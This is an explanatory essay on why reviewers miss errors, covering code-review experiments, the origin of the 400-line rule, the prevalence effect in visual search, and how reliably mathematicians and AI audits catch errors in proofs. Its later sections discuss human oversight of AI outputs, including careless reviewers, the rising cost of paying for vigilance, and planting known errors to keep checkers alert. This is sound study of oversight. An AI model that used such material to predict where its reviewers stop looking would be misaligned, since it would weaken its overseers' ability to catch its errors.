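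The true association could be somewhat stronger than 0.24. Half of the programmers scored 45 or more out of 50, which left little room to distinguish the good from the very good. People who volunteer for an hour and a half of code review are probably keener and more capable than most. The experiment can't show that memory was the cause, though, because researchers can't assign people a larger working memory, and people who differ in memory differ in other ways too. Baum and colleagues drew a fairly encouraging conclusion, that good reviewers largely learn the skill rather than being born with it.

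### Too much to hold, or too little effort

Baum and colleagues tested whether large changes defeat reviewers by overloading their working memory. If so, the performance of reviewers with low memory scores should have dropped more than that of others when they moved from the small change to the large ones. The difference was far from statistically significant, but with only 45 participants the study could have missed a real one. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether reviewers had tried hard and been overloaded or had put in less effort than the task needed.

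The second possibility is hard to dismiss because reviewers spent an average of 16 seconds on each line of the small change, but only seven seconds a line on change B and three on change A. Some of this difference was sensible, since change A contained a lot of code that had only been moved. Still, reviewers who spend a fifth as long on each line may miss defects for reasons unrelated to their memory capacity.

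The rewards may also have encouraged haste. The researchers offered three prizes of 200 euros and drew the winners from participants who had found more defects per hour than the median. Once the easy defects run out, the best way to protect that score is to stop. In their second large review, participants spent 21 minutes instead of 30 and found 3.0 defects instead of 3.7, but their defects per hour went up. An employer who wanted every defect found would be worse off.

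Everyone reviewed the small change first, so they may have found more in it because they were fresh. But they were also least familiar with the code and the reviewing tool then, which should have made them worse at finding defects. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the drop in swaps found, because reviewers found the swaps in change A about as often when they reviewed it last (40% and 32%) as when they reviewed it second (36% and 32%). The effects of fatigue and of a defect's position need separate evidence.

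A larger concern is that only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the small review finished all three. Those who left had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change, so a complete sample would probably have found even fewer of the mistakes in the large ones. The programmers had also never worked on this editor, and they could not see the rest of its code or ask the author questions. Real changes seldom contain nine or ten mistakes. For these reasons, 35% is a poor estimate of what reviewers catch at work, where they know the program. The fall in detection between small and large changes is more likely to carry over, though its size may differ.

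The experiment included a second test of the idea that reviewers suffer from overload. If they do, showing related parts of a change next to each other should help, because the reader has less to remember between one part and the next. Baum and colleagues had worked out rules for a good order in earlier research. Each participant saw the two large changes in different orders, usually one good and one bad. The clearest comparison kept each file's parts together in both orders. The 18 people in this group found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. The difference was larger among the 11 of them with below-median memory scores, who found 10.1 and 5.3, as the overload theory predicts.

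Neither difference was statistically significant, and the other comparisons gave less support. When the orders could mix parts from different files, the median favoured the good order (9.4 against 7.0) but the mean slightly favoured the bad one. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants to detect the effect they expected, but they had only 50, in groups of 18, 18 and 14. Twenty-six of the 50 rated the code change shown in the worse order as the more complicated of the two, while 13 said the opposite, and one participant described it as "pure code chaos". This suggests that people noticed the order, but the experiment doesn't establish whether order affects how many defects they find.

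### Where the 400-line rule comes from

*Factors affecting design inspection effectiveness in software development* (Raz and Yaung, 1997) studied inspections of software designs in industry. According to Baum and colleagues, it found that reviewers with smaller workloads detected defects more effectively. This agrees with the code review experiment above and extends its finding to designs. But records of ordinary work can't show that the workload itself was responsible, because teams with larger designs to review may also have had tighter deadlines or harder projects.

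Records from working projects are also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many defects there were to find. Baum and colleagues cite research by Rigby and others on open-source projects, in which reviewers found more defects in larger changes. The larger changes probably contained more defects to begin with, so reviewers could find more of them and still miss a greater share, which would be consistent with the findings above.

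The most familiar advice about size, to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, has the same weakness. Atlassian, which sells software for programmers, repeats the advice in *code review best practices* and credits it to a Cisco study. Cisco supplied the reviews, but Smart Bear, which made the reviewing tool Cisco was using, did the analysis.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives Smart Bear's own summary of the study. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers of a conferencing system reviewed every change before adding it to the program, producing 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. Defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines, fell dramatically in reviews of more than 200 lines. Smart Bear concludes that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 "the absolute maximum".

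Defect density measures the defects found per thousand lines, not the share of defects found, so it can fall while the detection rate stays the same. Suppose a reviewer finds two of the four defects in a 100-line change, and four of the eight in an 800-line change that is mostly moved code. The detection rate is 50% both times, but the density drops from 20 per thousand lines to five. Something like this could well have happened at Cisco. The totals imply an average of 1,280 lines per review, so some must have been enormous, and changes that large often contain a lot of copied or automatically generated code.

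Smart Bear interpreted low defect density in the opposite way when that suited the finding. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes before the review, and reviewers found hardly any defects. The company considered whether the notes had made reviewers check less, but after looking through 300 such reviews, it decided that authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, leaving few for reviewers to find. That may be right, but if low density can mean that there was little left to find, the low density of large reviews does not prove that reviewers were missing more.

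Part of the pattern may also be due to speed. According to AgileConnection, reviewers tended to find around 15 defects an hour, and more only when they had fewer than 150 lines to read. A reviewer who finds 15 defects in an hour has a defect density of 75 per thousand lines if they read 200 lines in that time, but only 15 per thousand if they read 1,000. Consistent with this, a passage from the study quoted in a blog post by Conley says that density was below average in 87% of cases when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour.

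The summary attributed the drop to reluctance rather than a mental limit. It argued that a reviewer "doesn't want to spend weeks doing the review" and so does a worse job on each file. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* now introduces the rule by stating that the brain can process only so much information at a time. The Cisco study did not measure memory or mental effort, so it supports this explanation no more than the original one.

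SmartBear also says that reviewing 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should uncover 70% to 90% of the defects. The Strathclyde students reviewed about 200 lines in just under 80 minutes and found 63% and 67%. Professionals might well reach SmartBear's range. But keeping to the line limit evidently guarantees very little by itself, since the professionals who reviewed the 233 lines of change B in less than half the recommended time found 35%.

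The experiment by Baum and colleagues gives a better reason than the Cisco data to prefer small changes, because the researchers knew how many defects there were. But it does not support a specific limit of 200 or 400 lines. A line limit also would not have helped the 12 of 50 programmers who missed the swapped arguments in a 31-line change.

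## Time, position and rarity as other causes of missed errors

Limited working memory is only one possible reason that reviewers miss more errors in a larger change. They may also run out of time, get tired before the end, grow used to finding nothing, or decide that a closer look isn't worth the trouble. Baum and colleagues could not separate overload from lack of effort.

Each explanation for missed errors predicts something different. If a judgment requires reviewers to hold more in mind than they can, it should stay hard however long they have. If they are short of time, the problem should go away when they get more. If they are tired, they should miss more errors late in the session. If they miss defects because defects are rare, they should miss the same defect more often when fewer items contain one, even if the items don't get longer or more complicated. If they aren't trying, they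 should improve when they have something to gain.

### Running out of time

A simple illustrative model shows how far limited time alone could explain missed errors. Suppose a change has n parts, two of which conflict, and a reviewer can find the conflict only by comparing those two. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The reviewer checks pairs at random without repeating any, spends a minute on each, always recognizes the conflict on reaching it, and stops after an hour.

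| Parts | Possible pairs | Chance of finding the conflict in an hour | Time needed to compare every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 32% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 50 | 1,225 | 5% | over 20 hours |

The detection rate falls from 100% to 5%, although no comparison involves more than two parts. Enough extra time would fix this completely, even though the drop would look like a collapse from the outside. By contrast, someone who can't reason about five interacting factors gains little from another three hours unless they find a way to split the problem or write some of it down.

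In the same model, reading 50 parts for a minute each takes only 50 minutes, so a shortage of time would mainly hide delocalized defects in large changes. Overload would have the same effect. Given the average review times for Baum and colleagues' three changes and one minute per pair, the model predicts detection rates of 100%, 23% and 13%. The actual rates for delocalized defects were 76%, 35% and 21%. The one-minute figure is arbitrary, so the resemblance proves little, but a shortage of time alone could plausibly produce a drop of this size. The correlation with memory scores is better evidence than the drop that memory matters, although people with good memories may simply compare things faster.

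Real reviewers choose what to check, and a good guess about where to look slows the decline. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts against a company's financial statement and could look up one line at a time. It caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them only with nine, which was enough to cover every line. When it had a single lookup, it picked the faulty line about twice as often as random choice would have, so the first lookup raised the catch rate far more than the average later one.

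### First file, last file

Reviewers who run short of time or energy will probably miss more errors towards the end of a review. GitHub and most similar tools list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 changes from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one review comment from a person. Files further down the list received fewer comments, with a correlation of −0.20 between position and number of comments, or −0.15 for comments on the first version alone. Both correlations are weak, but the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test.

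Fewer comments on later files don't necessarily mean that reviewers missed more defects there. A reviewer who sees the same problem in five files may mention it only in the first, but the researchers found this in only eight of the 100 changes they checked. Files with names early in the alphabet may also differ from the others in ways that attract more comments, but an experiment can rule out that explanation.

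Fregnan and colleagues gave 106 people, 72 of them software developers, a code change to review without telling them that it contained two defects. The change spanned five files, each between 44 and 63 lines long. The documentation for the discount file listed a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave level 2 nothing. The file that calculated shipping costs lacked a `break` statement, which ends one case before the next begins, so the program doubled the charge for the United Kingdom. One group saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the other group saw these two swapped.

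| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 61% (34 of 56) | 36% (18 of 50) |
| Missing `break` | 52% (26 of 50) | 43% (24 of 56) |

The difference is statistically significant for the discount but not for the missing `break`. The researchers report the discount result as 64% lower odds of finding the defect, but the share of people who found it fell by about two fifths. The odds fell further because they compare the people who found the defect with those who missed it, rather than with everyone.

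They suggest that position mattered more for the discount defect because finding that defect requires comparing the code with its documentation, while many programmers look for a missing `break` out of habit. That may be right, but both defects were harder to find in the last file, and the groups were so small that the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

The researchers also raise the possibility that reviewers had used up their working memory by the last file. Lost attention seems a more natural explanation, since the two defective files were unrelated and nobody had to remember the first to judge the last. On average, reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have been tired or impatient, or felt they had done enough. Asking them would not have settled the question, because 73% denied that position had affected whether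 they found the wrong discount.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research showing that people who watch for rare signals get worse at detecting them the longer they watch. But Baum and colleagues saw no such decline in the detection of swapped arguments over about an hour of review. Tools could at least reorder files to put the riskiest first, and two reviewers could start from opposite ends of the list.

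### Rare errors

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search displays somewhat like the X-ray images that airport baggage screeners examine. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare the prevalence effect.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and other objects with no time limit. Half of them could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

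| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Without corrections, misses tripled as tools became rarer, but false alarms fell to less than a tenth of their earlier rate. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages, is about 3.7 in all three rows, though the estimate is rough because there were so few false alarms. People had become more reluctant to report a tool but were no worse at telling whether one was there. The corrections support this too, since many participants had noticed the tool just after pressing the key for "absent". When they could take the answer back, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of misses.

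That conclusion has not held up well for difficult searches. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites later work in which letting people correct their answers made only a marginal difference when the task was hard. Trained professionals are affected too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects in each display when targets are rare. In that case the problem is again partly coverage, but the searchers themselves decide to stop early.

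Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that mind wandering accounts for much, but not all, of people's tendency to miss rare targets. They asked people to look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and after one in four displays asked whether they had been thinking about something else. The 27 people whose displays contained a T 10% of the time missed a larger share of the Ts than the 33 who saw one half the time. People also did worse when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers took this into account, rarity itself explained little more.

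The researchers randomly assigned people to rare or common targets but could not assign mind wandering, so its role is less certain. They had expected long runs of displays without a T to bore people. Boredom should have increased mind wandering on all displays, but the group with rare targets reported clearly more of it only on displays with a T.

Rarity can also make the usual remedy, adding more people, ineffective. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports one study in which 10% of the items contained a target and people labelling the data missed an average of 51.1% of the targets. Combining more people's judgments did not reduce the misses, because if each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority will usually miss it too. Flagging an item whenever at least one person objects would avoid this problem but produce more false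 alarms.

None of these people were reviewing code or documents. Fleck and Mitroff's participants spent less than three seconds on each display, and pressing a key out of habit is very unlikely to explain the errors missed by a reviewer who spends half an hour on a change. But a reviewer who almost never finds a defect could still come to expect none and stop early. If so, experiments that put nine or ten defects into one change overestimate the share of defects the same people would catch at work.

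### When better AI makes review harder

When an AI system becomes more accurate, reviewers see fewer errors and may catch a smaller share of them. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that review is also limited by capacity, meaning the time reviewers have available, not their memory. Reviewers can check every output properly only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. If V × L is greater than C, they have to skip some outputs or read them all less carefully.

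Greater AI accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce V × L. Reviewers still have to work out what kind of claim each output makes and respond to the ones they accept, and people may submit more work once the AI is good. Naito cites patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. His model is theoretical, and he limits it to fields such as peer review, where anyone can submit work and no mechanical check can show that it is correct.

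Errors that are harder to catch can still do less damage overall if there are fewer of them. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them defective, and a reviewer catches 75% of the defects, so five get through. If the error rate halves but the number of outputs doubles, there are still 20 defects, and a busier reviewer who catches only half of them lets ten through. But if the number of outputs stays at 1,000 and the error rate falls to 0.4%, only four defects get through even with no review.

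Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that better AI also makes vigilance more expensive (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Suppose that checking an item properly takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and catches 80% of errors, while not checking catches none. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be correct. If the AI gets 10% of items wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct item by eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile (1 ÷ 0.08). The minimum rises to $125 if the AI gets 1% wrong, and to $1,250 at 0.1%. The employer pays this bonus on nearly every item, because nearly every item is correct whether or not anyone checks it.

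Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when payment depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of incentives rises without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. With a simple bonus, the cost grows in proportion to 1/p. More sophisticated payment rules might slow this growth, but they can't cap the cost.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them. In the example above, if 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus of $25 for each one caught makes checking worth $1 an item (0.05 × 0.8 × $25), however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The average cost to the employer is also about $1 an item. Reviewers must not be able to recognize the planted errors without doing the check, so they suggest reusing real mistakes that have already been corrected. They tested the scheme only in simulations,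 with workers who respond to pay exactly as the theory assumes.

Planting errors also makes errors less rare, but the evidence from visual search is mixed on whether this helps people catch more of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce the prevalence effect, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

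Low effort isn't always a mistake, either. In *Counting the Bandages*, a lookup took three minutes and a missed error meant a loss of ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600). An employer who wants more checking than this calculation justifies has to treat missed errors as more harmful or make checking quicker. According to Wharton, oversight takes less effort when an AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people know where to look.

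It is unclear how much of the problem is lack of effort. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI of varying quality. According to Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with weaker AI or none. But the 36 people overseeing AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, and still never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. If reviewers miss errors because they don't know which check to make, paying them a bonus would not help.

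### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can affect the same review and their signs overlap, but letting people look again can help to distinguish them. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of catching them, but miss hard-to-see targets more consistently. The clearest evidence comes from changing one condition at a time, such as the time allowed or the number of defects, while keeping the work the same.

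| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Misses persist despite ample time and real effort, mainly where one judgment depends on many facts together | Divide the judgment, if its parts make sense separately, or move some of it onto paper or into a tool |
| Time | Reviewers never reach some comparisons, and find more when they have longer | Allow more time or give them less to review |
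| Fatigue | Reviewers find the same defect less often late in a session, and recover after a rest | Shorten sessions, add breaks and vary the order between reviewers |
| Rarity | Misses rise and false alarms fall when the same defects become less common | Add known errors with feedback, watch for extra false alarms, and let people correct hasty verdicts |
| Low effort | Reviewers skip checks they have the time and skill to make, and make them when the reward is higher | Reward them for catching planted errors, and direct checks to where errors are likely or costly |

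## How reliably mathematicians check proofs

Mathematicians who referee papers for journals have some advantages over the programmers in those experiments. They know the field and can return to a paper over several weeks. But proofs are about the most interdependent kind of writing there is. One bad step is enough to stop a proof from establishing its theorem, whereas a program with a bug may still do most of its job.

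The bad step may look correct on its own page. Suppose page 3 of a paper proves a lemma (a minor result used later) that holds only for odd numbers, and page 40 applies it to a number that, according to page 25, could be even. A referee can find the mistake only by connecting all three pages. This is a delocalized defect, like the swapped arguments in `columnMoved`, but with far more text between the parts that conflict.

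A proof may be wrong because of an error in another paper it relies on. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, describes an error in a refereed journal that led at least one author who relied on it to make further errors. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, quotes a mathematician whose doctoral student had checked all his own computations but still reached a false result, because a published paper the student had used contained a mistake.

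### What referees read and what they skip

Referees read mathematics papers less thoroughly than they could. In principle, they can repeat a paper's work just by reading it, whereas repeating the work of a chemistry paper would take a laboratory. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 technical reports by referees. When he asked how they check a paper, many began by saying that they don't read it line by line. They look for the outline of the argument, find the few crucial steps, and read those closely. On a famous problem, an expert may know in advance where the difficulty lies. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be".

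Referees also slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the method or a passage that suddenly gives less detail. They skip steps they think they could fill in themselves. One referee of a 34-page paper thought the first part was excellent and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

Smaller studies describe similar habits. In 2008 Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and found that they sometimes tried a claim on examples instead of deriving it. Examples can quickly expose a false claim, but they are weak evidence that a claim is true. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 41 × 41. Greiffenhagen also cites a survey of 54 mathematicians, who differed over whether they checked every detail of a paper or trusted certain authors. In another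 survey, only half of 13 editors expected referees to check all the details.

Referees usually know who wrote the paper, and they tend to read less closely when the author has a good record. Editors defended this as a sensible use of scarce time. But a referee may look harder when a well-known author moves into an unfamiliar area.

All these shortcuts are ways of guessing where an error is likely to be, and an expert's guess should be good. A referee typically spends eight to ten hours on a paper, though some recalled spending 50 hours or even six weeks. Within that time, it makes sense to concentrate on the hard steps. But authors and referees often find the same things plausible. The author has presumably already checked the hard steps carefully, so a mistake that survives is more likely to be in a step that seemed routine to both of them. A second referee could help, but most journals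 ask for only one report on correctness because each takes so much work.

Everyone Greiffenhagen interviewed held the author mainly responsible for a paper's correctness. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, the referee need only be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate. One editor considered the author 100% responsible and the referee 85%, knowing that the total was more than 100%.

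Referees rarely find a mistake that clearly invalidates a result. More often they report a gap, a step they can't follow, and ask the author to explain it. The author usually can, but the gap may also be a real error, and the referee often doesn't know which at the time. This is a useful way to review difficult work because referees can question a step without first proving it wrong.

Many mistakes are found only when somebody tries to use the result, and according to one editor, that person is usually the author. Another mathematician found a serious mistake in his own paper while checking the journal's final page proofs, after the referee had missed it. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses may never be found. These are mathematicians' accounts of their own practice, mostly at higher-ranking journals, and they don't show what share of errors referees catch.

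### Disagreement over a short proof

To measure how reliably mathematicians check proofs, researchers would need to know which proofs are valid, and mathematicians don't always agree. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

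Limited working memory does not explain this disagreement well, because the argument was short and the mathematics was elementary for everyone involved. The researchers also showed those who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most still accepted it. People who had merely overlooked a flaw would probably have changed their minds. Some may have been defending their earlier verdict, but the difference between pure and applied mathematicians also suggests that people had different standards for what a proof has to justify.

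The mathematicians who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. That makes sense, because someone who rejects a proof can point to a particular step, while someone who accepts it has only failed to find a bad one. A specific objection may therefore deserve more weight than a general assurance that the work is fine. But the study covered only one argument, and the greater confidence of those who rejected it doesn't show that they were right.

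Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement when they asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and they knew that many colleagues might not share their view. Standards seem to differ mainly on borderline cases, and the calculus argument may have been one.

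This consensus doesn't show that mathematicians are good at finding errors, because they agreed in accepting ordinary proofs, and a reviewer who approves everything would have agreed with them. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, cites a similar point by Benedikt Löwe about journals. Agreement between referees can't show whether they judge correctness reliably, because two referees who both skip the faulty step will agree on the wrong verdict.

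Experts can also disagree for years about a long proof. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought small changes could not fix, and Mochizuki replied that they had misread the papers. His own institute's journal published them in 2021, after a special committee that excluded him oversaw the submission. Most mathematicians have not accepted the proof. Researchers could not use these papers to test referees without first deciding who was right.

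### Proofs that nobody could check alone

Some proofs are too long for any one referee to check. In 1983 mathematicians announced that they had completed the classification of the finite simple groups, a proof that their list of these groups was complete. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to Fukui, the original proof takes up hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read all of it.

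The proof was also incomplete. One part, the "quasithin" case, remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of more than 1,200 pages. A referee could have checked any of the earlier articles perfectly without learning that this case was missing, because finding the gap required comparing the whole set of articles with the list of cases it had to cover. Specialists did much of this work informally. A historical study that Greiffenhagen cites describes the entire community as a "sieve" that separated local errors from serious ones.

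The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid of oranges on a market stall. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of referees, who after years of work were reportedly "99% certain" that the proof was correct but unable to check every calculation. The main paper came out in 2005 with that caveat.

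The amount of computation in Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture seems to have stopped the referees from checking all of it, whether or not any single step was too complex to understand. Their figure of 99% expressed how sure they felt that the proof was correct. It is not a measured error rate, because nobody knows how often panels that feel so sure are right. Hales later led a project in which a computer checked every step.

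Neither of these explanations fits the errors of Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Years after publishing one of his important papers, he found that a key lemma in it was wrong. Another well-known paper, which he wrote in 1989 and published in 1991, contained a false claim. He blamed trust, writing in a 2014 remark quoted by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". The journal editors described the same shortcuts.

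Errors like these can have practical consequences. Bernstein also lists a 2004 proof about the security of encryption schemes. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu pointed out an error in it and presented practical attacks on one of the schemes, OCB2, which had become an international standard.

Refereeing worked much better for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Nick Katz, one of the referees, had already sat through a course of lectures Wiles gave on it without noticing anything wrong. He then spent the summer going through the proof and emailing Wiles questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw, which he and Richard Taylor repaired about a year later.

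Katz missed the flaw in the lectures but found it as a referee, so it must have been within his ability to understand. As a referee he had far more time, could set his own pace, and could stop at any step he couldn't follow. Those conditions are rare, and a typical paper gets only a day or two of review. Fukui points out that the result Katz was checking was the most important in decades, and that the best possible experts were reading it.

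These cases are famous because something unusual happened, so they are a poor guide to how often review fails. They also involve different obstacles: a missing part, too much computation and misplaced trust. None of them shows that a referee's working memory was overloaded, although it may have been.

### How many published proofs are wrong

The algebraist George Bergman reviewed 84 published papers for *Mathematical Reviews*, and he read them more carefully than most of its reviewers. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through Bergman's reviews and counted 28 papers, a third of the total, with a serious error that referees had missed. Eleven of these had a false result as well as a faulty proof.

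Eight of the first 51 papers had false results. Two of them were false because they relied on other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. A referee who checked only the new reasoning could have missed both errors.

The sample was small and not random, it came from one man's field, and Lamport had to judge which mistakes were serious. He counted the errors in the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and was reassured to get 17 both times. But the second time he couldn't decide how to classify one review, and he chose the classification that made the totals match. When he wrote, he knew of no other data of this kind.

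AI has since made much larger checks possible. In a study for the benchmarking project MathArena, an OpenAI model searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. One of the researchers summarizes the study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Google DeepMind had its Gemini 4 model rewrite papers in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step, according to *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 新智元. On a smaller scale, *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes an AI audit of theorems from one of the field's most prestigious journals.

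| Source | Papers | What counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 84 published papers, mostly or all in algebra | Serious error in a proof or result | 33% (28) |
| Lamport | The same 84 | False result | 13% (11) |
| *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* | 50 from the *Annals* | Theorem false as stated because of a missing assumption | 14% (7) |
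| Proofs and Prompts | 656 preprints | Central claim needs reworking | 6% (39) |
| 新智元 | About 28,000, mostly preprints | AI flagged a key claim as disproved | 4% (1,109) |

These figures measure different things. Most of the missing assumptions in the *Annals* papers were trivial, and a specialist would probably supply them without noticing. DeepMind's team warns that a flag doesn't mean the original paper is wrong, and it had not contacted the authors. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) shows why such caution matters. Rivin's AI system reported error rates of 3.6% to 13.6% in different fields, but the paper describes no systematic check by people. In four of the seven Leonhard Euler papers where the system found errors, it judged that its own reasoning was also wrong.

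A search for counterexamples also can't find a bad proof of a true theorem, which may be the more common failure. As far as Bergman could tell, 17 of Lamport's 28 papers were of this kind. Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* repeats this remark and says that Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. She could repair all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems.

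If that pattern is general, referees who rely on their sense of what is plausible will let through many faulty proofs but fewer false theorems. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (Hales, 2013) gives an example of a false theorem that did get through. Waraskiewicz published it in 1937, Choquet generalized it in 1944, and Bing refuted it with a counterexample in 1948.

The MathArena researchers also checked 137 preprints from August and September 2026 and found major errors in only two (1.5%). The likely reason, according to Proofs and Prompts, is that some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. The researchers' check may also have missed errors, because more of the recent papers were partly AI-written and a model may have a harder time finding errors in an argument that AI produced.

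Published corrections cover only a small part of the errors in mathematics papers. Fukui cites Joseph Grcar's finding that mathematics journals publish very few corrections, though their papers don't have notably fewer errors than papers in other fields. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) explains in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that specialists often know about a mistake but leave the paper uncorrected. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers, and it flagged mistakes in five. He confirmed the mistakes in all five, one of which was his own paper.

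### Why the effect of length is unknown

The error rate in published papers is not enough to work out how often referees catch errors, because that also depends on how many papers had errors when submitted. Suppose a third of published papers contain a serious error, and authors correct everything a referee finds. If half of the papers had such an error when submitted, referees caught a third of the faulty ones. If two thirds did, referees caught half, and if only a third did, they caught none. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth.

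There also seems to be no study of how the detection rate changes with the length of a proof. Referees' reports are mostly confidential, and Greiffenhagen, who had no access to journal archives, relied on what his interviewees chose to share. Journal records would be hard to interpret even if researchers could get them. A long paper has more places for an error, but it may also have a more experienced author or a more careful referee, and important results get extra scrutiny.

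An experiment could avoid these problems by planting the same kind of error in proofs of, say, five, 20 and 80 pages, and giving the proofs to specialists who had not seen them. But finding enough reviewers could be hard. Baum and colleagues could not get enough programmers to finish even an hour of reviewing, and a mathematician may need days for one paper. An editor told Greiffenhagen that in some cases "maybe five people in the world" could read through all the details. To count false alarms, the researchers would also have to be sure the proofs contained no other errors.

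A cheaper study would use papers whose authors later corrected a mistake. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI systems on such papers. Even after eight attempts at each paper, the systems missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several other problems per paper, some of which may have been real errors that the authors never disclosed. Mathematicians could review the earlier versions of the same papers, and researchers could then compare detection rates for short and long proofs. The comparison would still leave out undiscovered errors.

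## How well people review the work of AI systems

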